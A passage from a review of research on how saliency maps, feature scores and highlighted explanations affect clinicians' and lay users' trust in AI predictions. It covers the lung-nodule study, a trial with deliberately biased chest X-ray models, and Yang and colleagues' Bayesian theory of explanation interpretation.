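The first melanoma study contained too few wrong predictions to show clearly how explanations affect trust in them. Gallée, Lisson and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model* by selecting cases so that the model was wrong half the time, although its reported accuracy was 93%.

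Six radiologists at a German university hospital used a model's predictions to help judge whether 36 nodules, small growths in the lung, were malignant. The model scores features that radiologists use, such as how round a nodule is and how sharp its edge looks, and bases its prediction on those scores. For 12 nodules, the radiologists saw only the prediction. For another 12 they also saw the feature scores, and for the last 12 they saw the prediction, the scores and prototypes, which are example images that illustrate each feature.

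The radiologists were most accurate with scores and prototypes when the model was right, and least accurate with them when it was wrong. Their confidence in correct predictions was about the same in all three formats, but their confidence in wrong predictions tended to rise as the explanations became more extensive.

The evidence is limited because only six people took part and each format came with different nodules, so some of the difference between formats may come from how hard the nodules were to assess. The radiologists also worked from a single flat slice instead of scrolling through a three-dimensional scan as they normally do. Gallée and colleagues think this may have made the radiologists less confident and easier to persuade.

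The explanations were scores and example images, not attribution maps, but they are relevant to the value of a match because the researchers built them from radiologists' own criteria. The radiologists liked them for that reason. Five of the six said the feature scores helped them judge malignancy, and several described the explanations as a reminder of the criteria or a second opinion. An explanation in familiar terms can be just as persuasive when the conclusion is wrong, since the model can correctly report that a malignant nodule has a smooth edge and still call the nodule benign.

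### Deliberately biased models

A much larger trial randomly assigned clinicians to see heatmaps or not. University of Michigan researchers ran the trial and published it in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2023. Malcom and Smith describe it for the university in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. The 457 participants were hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. They read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at the chest X-rays and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

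Participants first diagnosed some patients without help, then others with a model's ratings. Half of them also saw a heatmap of the areas of the X-ray that had influenced the model. Some ratings came from a reasonably accurate model and some from models the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or older. Its heatmaps highlighted signs of low bone density, which is common at that age and unrelated to pneumonia.

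Without a model, participants were correct about 73% of the time. The table shows the change from that baseline in percentage points.

| | Model's rating only | Rating with heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The biased models greatly reduced clinicians' accuracy, and heatmaps clearly did not restore it. Heatmaps may have helped somewhat, but the difference of about two points between the groups was not significant (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2).

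This result is discouraging if we hope that doctors will distrust a bad prediction when the match is bad. Many of the clinicians followed the model even though the highlights were medically irrelevant, the prediction was unreliable and they had the training to know better. In the cat-and-dog experiment, by contrast, students who saw boxes on trees expected the system to make more mistakes.

Sarah Jabbour, the trial's first author, told Malcom and Smith that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating. A doctor who sees a red patch over the ribs might take it for an imprecise marking of the lung and not realize that the model has inferred the patient's age from the bones. This is especially plausible because heatmaps on chest X-rays often miss the finding even when the model has detected it. The participants were also not radiologists, who might have found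 the patch stranger.

The trial measured diagnoses, so it gives only indirect evidence of reliance and no evidence of how much clinicians said they trusted the models. The researchers also did not vary how well the heatmaps matched an annotation while keeping the prediction the same. The standard and biased models differed in both the match and the prediction, so only the comparison between participants with and without heatmaps isolates an effect of the explanation.

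### Reviews of studies with clinicians

*How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI* (Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues, 2024) reviews studies that measured how explanations affect practising clinicians' trust. Ten of the 778 articles screened qualified. Five reported that explanations increased trust, three found no effect, and in two the effect depended on the explanation. All ten had a moderate or higher risk of bias.

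The five positive results look less impressive individually. In one study, 295 physicians in Taiwan said they were more inclined to trust and use AI if they could understand its results. In another, about 70% of pathologists who looked at images with highlighted areas agreed that the explanations had increased their trust. Both studies rely on clinicians' own opinions of how explanations affect them. A third study surveyed radiographers about their perceptions of AI, a fourth had only ten doctors, and a fifth did not clearly report how many clinicians took part or how it measured trust.

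One of the studies that found no effect comes closer to testing matching highlights. Gaube and colleagues gave 223 physicians advice on chest X-rays, with or without annotations on the image as an explanation. The annotations had little or no effect on trust or on how useful the physicians found the advice. Even so, they made the diagnoses of emergency and internal medicine physicians more accurate, but not those of radiologists, who presumably could find the abnormality unaided.

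In Naiseh and colleagues' study of chemotherapy prescriptions, 41 practitioners were more inclined to accept AI recommendations that came with explanations, but the explanations did not help them identify incorrect recommendations. In earlier interviews by the same team, some practitioners skipped the explanations, while others looked at them only to confirm what they already thought. A doctor who reads explanations only for confirmation will be reassured by one that closely matches their own reasoning, whether or not the recommendation is right.

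Rosenbacke and colleagues ended their search in March 2023, before the melanoma studies and the Michigan trial. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, searched up to November 2025 and included 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images. They find that attribution methods often improve clinicians' perceptions of a model, but that the effects on decisions and on automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine uncritically, are less clear. In several studies, explanations that use similar cases or named features were associated with improvements in both perceptions and objective measures.

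This comparison between methods is tentative because the studies differ in many ways besides the type of explanation, and many are small. Ud Din and colleagues put every study with fewer than ten clinicians in their highest category for risk of bias. The lung-nodule study, with six radiologists, would fall in that category.

### What clinicians say they do

Interview responses differ from the measurements. When researchers ask clinicians what makes them trust a model, many say its reasons should match their own.

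For *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses who work in Australian intensive care and showed them a prototype that warns up to eight hours ahead that a patient may deteriorate. Each warning came with two lists of the three factors that had contributed most, one from each of two explanation methods. For one patient, the top factor from the first method was the vital sign that had triggered the alarm, but the second method's list did not include that sign.

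Twelve of the 14 participants said they trust a tool more when it fits their own way of thinking about a patient. One senior doctor preferred one method's explanation because "it fits with my ground truth". But participants were not greatly troubled when the two methods disagreed, as long as the warning was right. Six said they trusted accurate predictions more than accurate explanations. A senior nurse would take a warning seriously even with a poor explanation, because finding out what is wrong with the patient is the staff's job.

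*Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support* (Wu, Vera and colleagues, 2026) reports another interview study, in which 16 HIV care staff in South Carolina saw a prototype that displays a patient's risk of treatment failure and a LIME explanation of the factors behind it. Staff with clinical roles looked first for the amount of virus in the blood and the count of CD4 cells (the immune cells that HIV attacks), because they already use both to judge whether treatment is working. Staff also wanted the model to include circumstances such as homelessness, which they take into account themselves.

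Participants rated their trust in the prototype at 3.96 out of 5 on average. Nobody rated a version without explanations, so it is unclear whether the explanations raised trust. The prototype was a static mock-up with three illustrative patients, so participants could not find out whether its predictions were accurate.

These accounts show what clinicians believe about their own trust, but people sometimes misjudge what influences them. The intensive care staff also saw only correct warnings, so we can't tell from the interviews whether a familiar explanation would have led them to accept a false one. In the lung-nodule study, the radiologists reported that the explanations were helpful, but their confidence ratings suggested that the same explanations made wrong predictions more convincing.

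When clinicians speak of a tool that fits their thinking, they may mean more than that its reasons match theirs. The intensive care staff included the tool's predictions, and said that a conflict with their own judgement of the patient would undermine trust. In the melanoma study, Chanda and colleagues could separate agreement on the diagnosis from agreement on the reasons. They found that trust differed greatly with agreement on the diagnosis but only very slightly with agreement on the reasons.

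A participant in the HIV study said they would not need to open the explanation if the predicted risk matched their own impression of the patient, but "might click on it" to find out why if it didn't. The dermatologists' eye movements are consistent with this habit. If doctors generally do this, explanations would matter most when doctor and model disagree, and the melanoma study left out those cases when it correlated overlap with trust.

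## Psychological theories of why a match affects trust

Doctors who accept a prediction because it fits their own view are using their own judgement as the standard for the model. Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, formalise this idea for saliency maps. In their theory, people start by assuming that a classifier will decide as they would, and they interpret its map by comparing it with the one they would have drawn. Agreement with human annotations therefore directly affects people's beliefs about which answer the classifier gave, but linking those beliefs to trust requires further assumptions.

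### Comparing the map with one's own

Suppose a person sees a photograph $x$ and a saliency map $e$, but not the prediction, and has to work out which label $c$ the classifier chose. Yang and colleagues describe the person's reasoning with Bayes' rule:

$$P(c \mid e, x) = \frac{p(e \mid c, x)\, P(c \mid x)}{\sum_{c'} p(e \mid c', x)\, P(c' \mid x)}$$

The prior, $P(c \mid x)$, is the person's belief, before seeing the map, that the classifier chose label $c$, and $P(c \mid e, x)$ is their belief afterwards. The likelihood, $p(e \mid c, x)$, is the probability that the person would have explained label $c$ with this map. The sum over all candidate labels $c'$ makes the beliefs add up to 1.

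The likelihood depends on how similar the observed map is to $h_c$, the map the person would draw for label $c$:

$$p(e \mid c, x) = \lambda \exp\big[-\lambda\,(1 - \mathrm{sim}(e, h_c))\big]$$

The positive decay rate $\lambda$ sets how fast the likelihood falls as the two maps become less alike. It is the only number in the theory that Yang and colleagues had to fit to data. They took the exponential shape from the psychologist Roger Shepard, who showed in 1987 that how much people generalise from one thing to another falls roughly exponentially as the two become less similar.

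For the similarity itself they use cosine similarity, where $e_i$ and $h_{c,i}$ are the values of the two maps at pixel $i$:

$$\mathrm{sim}(e, h_c) = \frac{\sum_i e_i\, h_{c,i}}{\sqrt{\sum_i e_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i h_{c,i}^2}}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 when the maps have the same pattern and 0 when they have no highlighted pixels in common. If both maps contained only zeros and ones, it would equal the square root of precision times recall, so it is similar to F1.

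With two candidate labels, the formulas simplify to

$$\frac{P(c_1 \mid e, x)}{P(c_2 \mid e, x)} = \frac{P(c_1 \mid x)}{P(c_2 \mid x)} \times \exp\big[\lambda\,(\mathrm{sim}(e, h_{c_1}) - \mathrm{sim}(e, h_{c_2}))\big]$$

Suppose the person initially finds both labels equally likely and the decay rate is 5. If the observed map has a similarity of 0.8 to the map they expect for the first label and 0.3 to the one for the second, the exponential is $e^{2.5}$, or about 12. Their belief that the classifier chose the first label rises from 0.5 to about 0.92. If the similarities are 0.50 and 0.45, their belief rises only to about 0.56.

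Under this formula, only the difference between the two similarities matters, so a map that fits both labels equally well gives no clue about which one the model chose. This is a limitation in medicine, where a radiologist would probably outline the same nodule whether the diagnosis was "benign" or "malignant". Even a map that matches the outline perfectly would then not help a reader infer the model's diagnosis.

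### Testing the theory

Yang and colleagues tested the theory on 89 photographs, of which ResNet-50, an image classifier, had labelled 30 correctly and 59 wrongly. In the classification experiment, participants saw two labels for each photograph and said which one they thought the classifier had chosen. One was the true label, and the other was the classifier's wrong answer or, if the classifier had been right, a label it often confuses with the true one. Forty-one participants saw only the photographs, and the researchers used their answers as the prior. Another 46 also saw saliency maps.

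In a separate experiment, 65 people drew around the object named by the true label, and 72 others drew around the regions they believed had led the classifier to the other label. The averages of these drawings served as the expected maps.

The table shows how often participants' answers matched the classifier's, along with the theory's predictions.

| | Classifier wrong | Classifier right |
|---|---|---|
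| Participants without maps | 33% | 86% |
| Participants with maps | 47% | 83% |
| Theory's prediction with maps | 45% | 84% |

Without maps, participants expected the classifier to give the true label 73% of the time. People find such photographs easy, so this fits the assumption that they expect a classifier to decide as they do. The maps helped participants recognise mistakes, but even with maps they identified the classifier's wrong answer slightly less than half the time. On 33 of the 89 photographs, the map made their answers less accurate.

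The rank correlation between the theory's predictions and participants' answers, photograph by photograph, was 0.86. Yang and colleagues had not registered this analysis in advance, though they had registered their main hypotheses. The correlation is high, but part of it must come from the prior, which they measured on the same photographs. To find out what the other parts of the theory contribute, they replaced or removed one part at a time and measured how much the squared prediction error grew:

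| Altered version | Increase in error (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| Prior only, ignoring the map | 0.014 (0.004 to 0.024) |
| Pixel-by-pixel difference in place of cosine similarity | 0.005 (0.001 to 0.010) |
| Likelihood that does not fall steadily with dissimilarity | 0.015 (0.005 to 0.025) |

All three versions did significantly worse than the full theory. The maps changed the share of matching answers by 8 percentage points on average, with a standard deviation of 17, which implies an error of about 0.035 for the prior alone. The full theory's error is roughly 40% lower. The version with the wrong kind of likelihood did no better than ignoring the map.

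One weakness is that the theory is about the map a person would draw themselves, but the test used average maps drawn by other people. Yang and colleagues also excluded participants whose drawings differed greatly from the average, including 95 of the 160 who drew maps for the true label. They wanted to remove people who weren't paying attention, but they may also have removed some who had a different idea of what mattered. The theory may work less well where experts disagree, as the dermatologists in the melanoma study did about the features of a lesion.

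### From the classifier's answer to trust

In practice, people usually see the prediction and want to know whether it is right. Yang and colleagues did not ask participants whether they trusted the classifier or would follow its predictions, so any conclusion about trust from their study is an inference.

A match may affect trust because people who think a classifier reasons as they do also expect it to be right about as often as they are. A matching map would then confirm their assumption, and a clashing map would undermine it. Under the formula, a clashing map can have a much larger effect. If someone is already 90% sure that the classifier chose the first label, a map with similarities of 0.8 and 0.3 raises their belief to 99%. Reversing the similarities lowers it to 42%.

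The formula does not predict the similar asymmetry in the cat-and-dog experiment, where background highlights lowered perceived accuracy and sensible ones did not raise it. A box on a tree is equally unlike the maps people would draw for "cat" and for "dog". Both similarities are close to zero, so belief should not change. To explain why the students expected more mistakes, the theory would have to allow for a classifier that reaches its answer for reasons no person would have.

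### Violated expectations

In *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?* (2026), Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues measured trust directly and looked for the psychological step that leads to it. They asked 218 people to rate how well six applicants suited a job as an insurance and finance clerk. For each applicant, participants read a CV and saw an algorithm's suitability score between 0% and 100%. Three scores were accurate, and the researchers had set the other three 40% too low. After each applicant, participants said whether they had expected the score and how much they trusted the algorithm.

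| | Accurate scores | Scores set too low |
|---|---|---|
| Expectation violation, from 1 to 5 | 2.74 | 3.36 |
| Trust, from 1 to 5 | 2.97 | 2.53 |
| Distance between participant's rating and the score | 14.7 points | 26.9 points |

The researchers then used a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. Accurate scores lowered expectation violation by 0.62 points, and each point of violation was associated with 0.72 points less trust. The product, 0.45, is nearly the whole effect of accuracy on trust. For reliance, violated expectations accounted for only 5.3 of the 12.3 points by which accuracy changed the distance from the score. Hunsicker and colleagues suggest that the rest may be due to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number you have just seen.

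The analysis doesn't establish that violated expectations cause distrust. Participants answered both questions at about the same time, so people who already distrusted the algorithm may have been more inclined to call its scores unexpected. The researchers also made expectation violation central only while writing the paper. Their registered plan had the system's perceived competence as the intermediate step.

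This experiment tested expectations about the score, but the explanations provide some evidence about expectations for reasons. Half of the participants also saw a bar chart of how five features, such as final grade and English skills, had affected the score. When a score was too low, the researchers had also biased the bars. In one chart, English skills lowered the score of an applicant whose CV listed fluent English.

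Hunsicker and colleagues expected such contradictions to make the errors more obvious, but found no sign of this. Participants who saw charts stayed closer to the wrong scores than those who didn't, and felt they understood the algorithm better. Perhaps they didn't compare the bars with the CVs, or perhaps having any explanation reassured them. An unexpected score affected trust, but an unreasonable explanation apparently did not. Similarly, in the melanoma study, trust varied much more with agreement on the diagnosis than with agreement on the reasons.

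### Reasoning without a comparison

A mismatch between a model's reasons and a person's own is only one of several grounds for rejecting a prediction. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) asked 26 people to think aloud while they predicted incomes and classified biographies with a model's help. Participants overrode the model in three situations: when they had a strong view of the answer themselves, when the explanation relied on features they thought were wrong, and when they suspected that AI handles that kind of case badly. Most participants had used machine learning often or considered themselves experts, so other users may notice AI's limitations less readily.

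People can also use attributions without asking whether they make sense. In *CoAX*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) studied how people work out a model's prediction from a table of five features, such as the alcohol and sulphate content of a wine. They listened to 20 students thinking aloud, turned the students' strategies into small computer models, and fitted these to the answers of 335 people online.

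Some participants saw signed attributions, with bars pointing towards one label or the other. The students who saw these all ended up with the same strategy, which was to add up the bars, often counting only the largest. Bin Rawshan and colleagues write it roughly as

$$P(\text{label 1}) = \sigma\Big(\zeta \sum_r a_r\Big)$$

where $a_r$ is the attribution of feature $r$, positive if it favours label 1. The number $\zeta$ sets how sensitive the person is to the total, and the function $\sigma$ converts the result into a probability between 0 and 1. If alcohol scores +0.5, sulphates +0.1 and acidity −0.3, the total is 0.3. With $\zeta = 5$, the person would choose label 1 with a probability of about 0.82.

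The formula does not include what the person would have marked, so someone who thinks alcohol has nothing to do with a wine's quality can still add up the bars and get the right answer. The study made this approach likely, because the researchers chose topics that would limit the influence of prior knowledge and replaced the label names with "Label 1" and "Label 2". Participants therefore had few expectations for an attribution to match or violate. The comparison that Yang and colleagues describe may happen only when people know, or think they know, what the evidence should look like.

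Other participants saw only how important each feature was, not the direction of its effect, and their strategies varied more. In 37% to 39% of sessions across the three datasets, the best-fitting strategy was to add up the scores, guessing their directions from earlier cases. In another 22% to 35%, it was to ignore the explanation. Bin Rawshan and colleagues suggest that saliency methods may be harder to interpret if they discard negative scores, as Grad-CAM does. However, they studied only tables, and scores may be harder to add up across a picture.

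The strategy models predicted people's answers better than standard machine learning models, but part of this advantage came from having more parameters. On a measure that penalises extra parameters, a small neural network did better than the strategy models for signed attributions (21.3 against 25.7, where lower is better). Bin Rawshan and colleagues point out that CoAX does not cover trust. A person can be very good at predicting a model's answers without thinking they are right.

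### Biases in reading highlighted text

People must see an attribution map accurately before they can compare it with their own reasons. In *See What I Mean?*, Labarta, Hoang and colleagues (2025) divide understanding an explanation into perceiving it, comprehending it and interpreting what it implies about the model. They gave 455 people tasks with heatmaps in different colour schemes. Participants' answers were right 51% of the time on average, but their average confidence was 73%. Visually impaired participants performed about as well as others but were less confident, and a colour scheme designed for people with colour vision deficiency did not close the gap in confidence.

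Text distorts how people read explanations in its own ways. *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues, 2022) showed people sentences with words shaded in red and asked them to rate, from 1 to 7, how important a particular word had been to the model. In the first two studies the shading was random, so words with the same shade deserved the same rating. In the first, 50 people read English reviews, and in the second, 25 read German sentences for a fact-checking task. In the third, 60 people read English reviews with shading from integrated gradients.

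Shade had by far the strongest effect in the first study, as it should, but word length affected ratings in all three studies. In the first study, ratings rose with length up to about eight letters and then fell. Longer words have a larger coloured area, which may make them look more important. A word's position in the sentence affected ratings only in the German study.

The first study also found a bias directly relevant to agreement, in which people gave higher ratings to words with a strong positive or negative meaning, even when the shading was the same. Schuff and colleagues think readers partly replaced the question of what mattered to the model with the easier question of what mattered to them. One participant gave a strongly shaded full stop only 3 out of 7, "even though the AI coded it as red color", because they couldn't see why it would be important.

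Readers may therefore perceive a closer match than an agreement score indicates. People who annotate reviews tend to mark emotional words, and readers overestimate how much such words mattered to the model. If a model relies on "superb" and on a full stop, a reader may notice "superb" and discount the full stop, though both count equally toward F1. However, the effect of emotional meaning was not significant in the third study, so it may be weaker with real attributions.

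Neighbouring words also affect how important a word seems. In *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023) repeated the rating task with 100 people and sentences from Wikipedia. When the shading was random, a moderately shaded word seemed more important if a more strongly shaded word came just before it in the same phrase, as "New" does in "New York". A strongly shaded neighbour from outside the phrase made it seem less important. When the shading came from a real attribution method, neighbours also changed the ratings, but the effect within phrases came from the word on the right. Word length biased the ratings again with both kinds of shading.

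A different display can remove some of these biases. When Schuff and colleagues replaced the shading with a bar above each word, word length no longer affected the ratings, since every word had the same space for its bar. But people still judged each word relative to the others in its sentence.

### How display changes the apparent fit

*Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations* (Zhao, Li and Berger, 2023) tested whether the same saliency map seems to fit an object better in one display than in another. The study used Grad-CAM maps with an imperfect fit, because maps that fit very well or very badly are easy to judge. Thirty people saw the maps as heatmaps, 30 as contour lines and 30 as plain masks that showed only the pixels above a cut-off. For each photograph, participants looked at nine versions of one map with different display settings and selected all that captured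 the object.

Participants accepted more versions when the intersection over union was higher, especially with heatmaps and contours. An increase of 0.1 went with about 0.8 more accepted versions for heatmaps and 0.9 for contours, but only 0.4 for masks. Heatmaps and contours show where the scores are low, so viewers can disregard a faint patch on the background, whereas every visible pixel in a mask looks equally important.

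The kind of error also mattered. On average, people accepted 3.6 of the nine versions when the map extended beyond the object and 2.4 when it covered too little of it. The ratings of cat and dog maps in Mohseni's study showed the same preference. People also accepted fewer versions when the scores were scattered over the image than when they were concentrated. Intersection over union does not measure these differences, and Zhao and colleagues found that responses varied considerably between maps with similar intersection over union.

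Designers could therefore make a map seem to fit better without changing the model or the attribution method. If a map extends past the edges of a tumour, they can raise the cut-off to shrink the highlighted area until it looks about right. Zhao and colleagues built a prototype that predicts, for each setting, whether people will think the map fits the object. They intend it to help designers anticipate how viewers will respond, and they did not measure trust. But if people trust a prediction more when the map seems to fit, a designer could use the prototype to create unwarranted trust in a bad model just by adjusting the display.

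## Studies of whether human-like highlights lead to better decisions

Unwarranted trust does harm when people act on it, so several researchers have studied decisions as well as ratings. Typically, participants see a mixture of right and wrong predictions and say which are which. Suppose the model is right with probability $p$, and a person accepts its right predictions with probability $a$ and its wrong ones with probability $b$. The share of predictions that the person judges correctly is then

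$$p\,a + (1 - p)(1 - b)$$

Useful highlights would raise $a$, lower $b$, or both. Highlights that raise both by the same amount make people accept more predictions but no better at telling correct predictions from wrong ones. Convincing explanations often seem to have this effect, though few studies have tested it with human-made highlights.

### Human highlights with right and wrong answers

Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024), in *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, collected human highlights and showed them to other people as if an AI had produced them. They used a question-answering dataset in which the answer to each question appears in a short passage. Forty people recruited online answered four questions each and explained their answers by either highlighting words in the passage or writing an explanation. This produced 74 sets of highlights and 82 written explanations. On average,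 people highlighted about 15 words in passages of 125 to 175 words.

The machine highlights explained answers from a version of BERT. Pafla and colleagues computed them with integrated gradients and with conservative LRP, a method that passes the score of an answer back through the network layer by layer and divides it among the words. They then measured how far the machine highlights covered the set $H$ of words that a person had highlighted, where $y_i$ is the machine's score for word $i$:

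$$\text{overlap} = \frac{1}{|H|} \sum_{i \in H} \big(1 - |1 - y_i|\big)$$

If the scores run from 0 to 1, this is the average machine score of the human-highlighted words. The overlap was about 21%, ranging from 16% to 24% depending on the attribution method and on whether the person and the model were both right or both wrong. The formula ignores machine highlights on all other words, so it resembles recall and doesn't penalise a method for scattering its highlights. The machine highlights were scattered across the passage. To make them look more human, the researchers displayed only the 15 highest-scoring words.

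In the main experiment, 136 new participants each judged eight answers, four right and four wrong. They did not know how often the AI was wrong, and they could earn a small bonus by judging all eight correctly. Each participant saw one kind of explanation, or none, so each group had only about 15 people.

Participants rated human highlights more helpful than either kind of machine highlight, and 1.2 points more helpful than integrated gradients on a five-point scale. But they found highlighting only the AI's answer in the passage about as helpful as human highlights, even though it requires no insight into anyone's reasoning. Self-reported trust did not differ significantly between the kinds of highlights. Among written explanations, participants trusted sentences taken from the passage more than explanations by ChatGPT.

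The ratings did not predict how well people judged the answers:

| Highlights | Answers judged correctly |
|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 97 of 120 (80.8%) |
| None | 95 of 120 (79.2%) |
| Conservative LRP | 87 of 120 (72.5%) |
| Human | 92 of 128 (71.9%) |
| AI's answer only | 86 of 120 (71.7%) |

Integrated gradients had the lowest ratings for helpfulness, quality, satisfaction and trust, but the people who saw its highlights scored highest. Pafla and colleagues suggest that the unconvincing highlights made people check the answers more carefully. People did take longer with integrated gradients than with human highlights. However, the differences in the table are not statistically significant (p = 0.28), and people without any highlights did almost as well, so the higher score may be due to chance.

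Another weakness of the comparison is that the human highlights came with people's answers, while the machine highlights came with BERT's. A person who misreads a passage may make a more believable mistake than BERT does, which would make wrong answers in the human condition harder to spot regardless of the highlights.

### How much the 50% accuracy rate explains

Across the highlight and written-explanation conditions, people who trusted the AI more tended to judge a smaller share of answers correctly (correlation −0.38). People who were more satisfied with the explanations (−0.25) or found them more helpful (−0.26) also tended to do worse.

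An AI that is wrong half the time makes such a result likely, because anyone who accepts every answer scores only 50%. To see how much the rate matters, imagine two people with fixed habits:

| | Trusting person | Sceptical person |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts right answers | 98% | 90% |
| Accepts wrong answers | 65% | 35% |
| Judges correctly if the AI is right 50% of the time | 66.5% | 77.5% |
| Judges correctly if the AI is right 90% of the time | 91.7% | 87.5% |

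Given their habits, the sceptical person does better than the trusting one when the AI is right less than about 79% of the time, and worse when it is right more often. The negative correlation therefore doesn't mean that trust generally leads to worse decisions. Pafla and colleagues acknowledge that their design rewarded distrust.

It is also possible that poor performance caused the high trust, rather than the reverse. Participants rated their trust after judging all eight answers, and they never learned which were wrong. Someone who missed the mistakes would have thought the AI was nearly always right and so had good reason to trust it.

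The AI's accuracy rate doesn't explain everything, though. Participants accepted 95% of the right answers but also 48% of the wrong ones, so 90% of their mistakes were accepted wrong answers. A more accurate AI would have given them fewer chances to make this mistake, but wouldn't necessarily have made them better at noticing wrong answers. The rate also can't explain why people preferred human highlights, since every group saw four right and four wrong answers.

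Whether an answer was correct affected people's opinion of its explanation more than the type of explanation did. People rated human highlights as better in quality than integrated gradients only when the answer was correct. Pafla and colleagues suspect that people check whether the highlights cover the words they would have chosen, a tendency they call explanation confirmation bias. They noticed it in themselves while preparing the study, when machine highlights pleased them by falling on the words they expected and frustrated them otherwise. If people do judge explanations this way, highlights that support a person's misreading of the passage may reassure them.

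### Accepting right and wrong advice alike

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) studied whether explanations improve decisions when a model is about as accurate as the people using it. In *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?*, participants judged whether reviews were positive or negative, or answered multiple-choice questions from a law-school admission test. Some saw the model's recommendation with its confidence score, and others also saw an explanation. The explanations included highlighted words for the reviews and were written arguments from human experts for the law questions.

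People working with the model often did better than people or the model alone, but showing them explanations helped no more than showing them the model's confidence score. Explanations made people more likely to accept the model's recommendation whether it was right or wrong, so both $a$ and $b$ in the formula above went up.

Without the expert-written condition, one could blame the poor results on clumsy machine explanations. An expert can write a clear, sensible argument for an answer, and it will sound convincing even when the answer is wrong. Better writing can't solve this problem, because the explanation argues for the model's recommendation whether it is right or wrong. The law-question explanations were full arguments rather than highlights, so they offer only indirect evidence about annotation agreement.

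Random highlights on hotel reviews also made people more likely to accept predictions, and the explanations in the first melanoma study may have made dermatologists more likely to accept wrong diagnoses. A highlight can have this effect without matching human judgement, but a close match removes one possible sign that the prediction is wrong.

### What human attention maps contain

Human highlights could still be useful if they contain better evidence than machine highlights do. To test this, Müller, Thoß and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability is in the Eye of the Beholder*, hid 95% of each picture and asked people to recognise the scene from the rest. The visible 5% came from one of four sources:

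- Gaze: the places where an earlier group of 25 people had looked while classifying the picture.
- Drawings: the areas that the same group had outlined as most relevant.
- Grad-CAM, applied to a network trained to recognise scenes.
- XRAI, which divides the picture into regions and ranks them by their integrated-gradients scores for the same network.

The 60 pictures showed objects (lighthouses and windmills), rooms (offices and dining rooms) and landscapes (deserts and wheat fields). Participants saw a label and then a fragment, and pressed a key to say whether they matched. In the first experiment, a wrong label could be wildly wrong, such as "desert" for part of an office. The second used only similar scenes, such as "windmill" for part of a lighthouse, so people had to look more carefully. Its 24 participants made the following shares of errors:

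| Source of the visible 5% | Objects | Rooms | Landscapes | All pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze | 4.0% | 6.2% | 12.9% | 7.7% |
| Drawings | 4.2% | 9.0% | 10.4% | 7.8% |
| Grad-CAM | 15.0% | 6.0% | 15.0% | 12.0% |
| XRAI | 7.5% | 16.2% | 19.4% | 14.4% |

Fragments based on human attention were easier to recognise overall, but the advantage depended on the scene. Grad-CAM was as good as human attention for rooms, where it tended to reveal things like the dishes on a dining table. It did badly with objects because it often showed the bottom of a lighthouse or windmill instead of the more distinctive top. XRAI often highlighted a window, a chair seat or a dark computer screen, which people found hard to identify without the surrounding room.

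Later, 32 of the participants rated how well each fragment represented its scene, and their ratings largely followed the same pattern. Fragments based on gaze and drawings averaged 7.9 and 7.8 out of 10, compared with 7.0 for Grad-CAM and 6.3 for XRAI. In this task, the ratings were a fair guide to how useful the fragments were.

The researchers also tested the network on the fragments. Its top five guesses, out of 365 possible scenes, included the correct one for 32% of the drawings but only 13% of the gaze fragments, although people found the two almost equally easy. For the Grad-CAM and XRAI fragments, which were supposed to show what this network relied on, the figures were only 15% and 17%. The network may have done poorly on gaze fragments because they often consisted of many separate blobs with sharp edges.

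These experiments show that human attention maps contain good evidence about what is in a picture. But participants did not see any AI predictions or rate their trust. In normal use, the whole picture is visible, so a person can find the lighthouse without help. A map that highlights it gives little evidence of whether the model labelled it correctly.

### Whether automatic scores predict usefulness

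If annotation agreement made highlights useful, maps with higher agreement scores should help people more. Three studies tested whether automatic scores predict usefulness. *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) studied only annotation agreement. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) studied faithfulness but not annotation agreement. *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025) studied both.

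| Study | Measures of annotation agreement | Measures of faithfulness | What participants did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues | Pointing game, intersection over union, share of maps with overlap above 0.5 | None | Accepted or rejected a label |
| Colin and colleagues | None | Deletion | Predicted the classifier's answers on new pictures |
| Kares and colleagues | Share of the map's total score inside the annotated box | Deletion, insertion, monotonicity | Estimated the classifier's accuracy |

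#### Accepting or rejecting a label

Nguyen and colleagues showed 320 online participants a picture with a classifier's label and confidence score. Some also saw a map from Grad-CAM or from extremal perturbation, a method that searches for the small set of pixels that best supports the label. Others saw the three most similar training pictures with the same label. Another group saw a map from a separate program that highlights whatever object stands out, without using the classifier.

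The last map is a valuable control because it usually looks sensible, covering the object a person would notice, but contains no information about how the classifier reached its answer. The experiments on random highlights had no such control.

One third of the pictures had correct labels, one third had wrong ones, and one third were pictures that the researchers had subtly altered to make the classifier fail. Participants judged the following shares of labels correctly:

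| Shown with the label and confidence score | Everyday pictures | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Map that ignores the classifier | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar training pictures | 76.1% | 57.2% |

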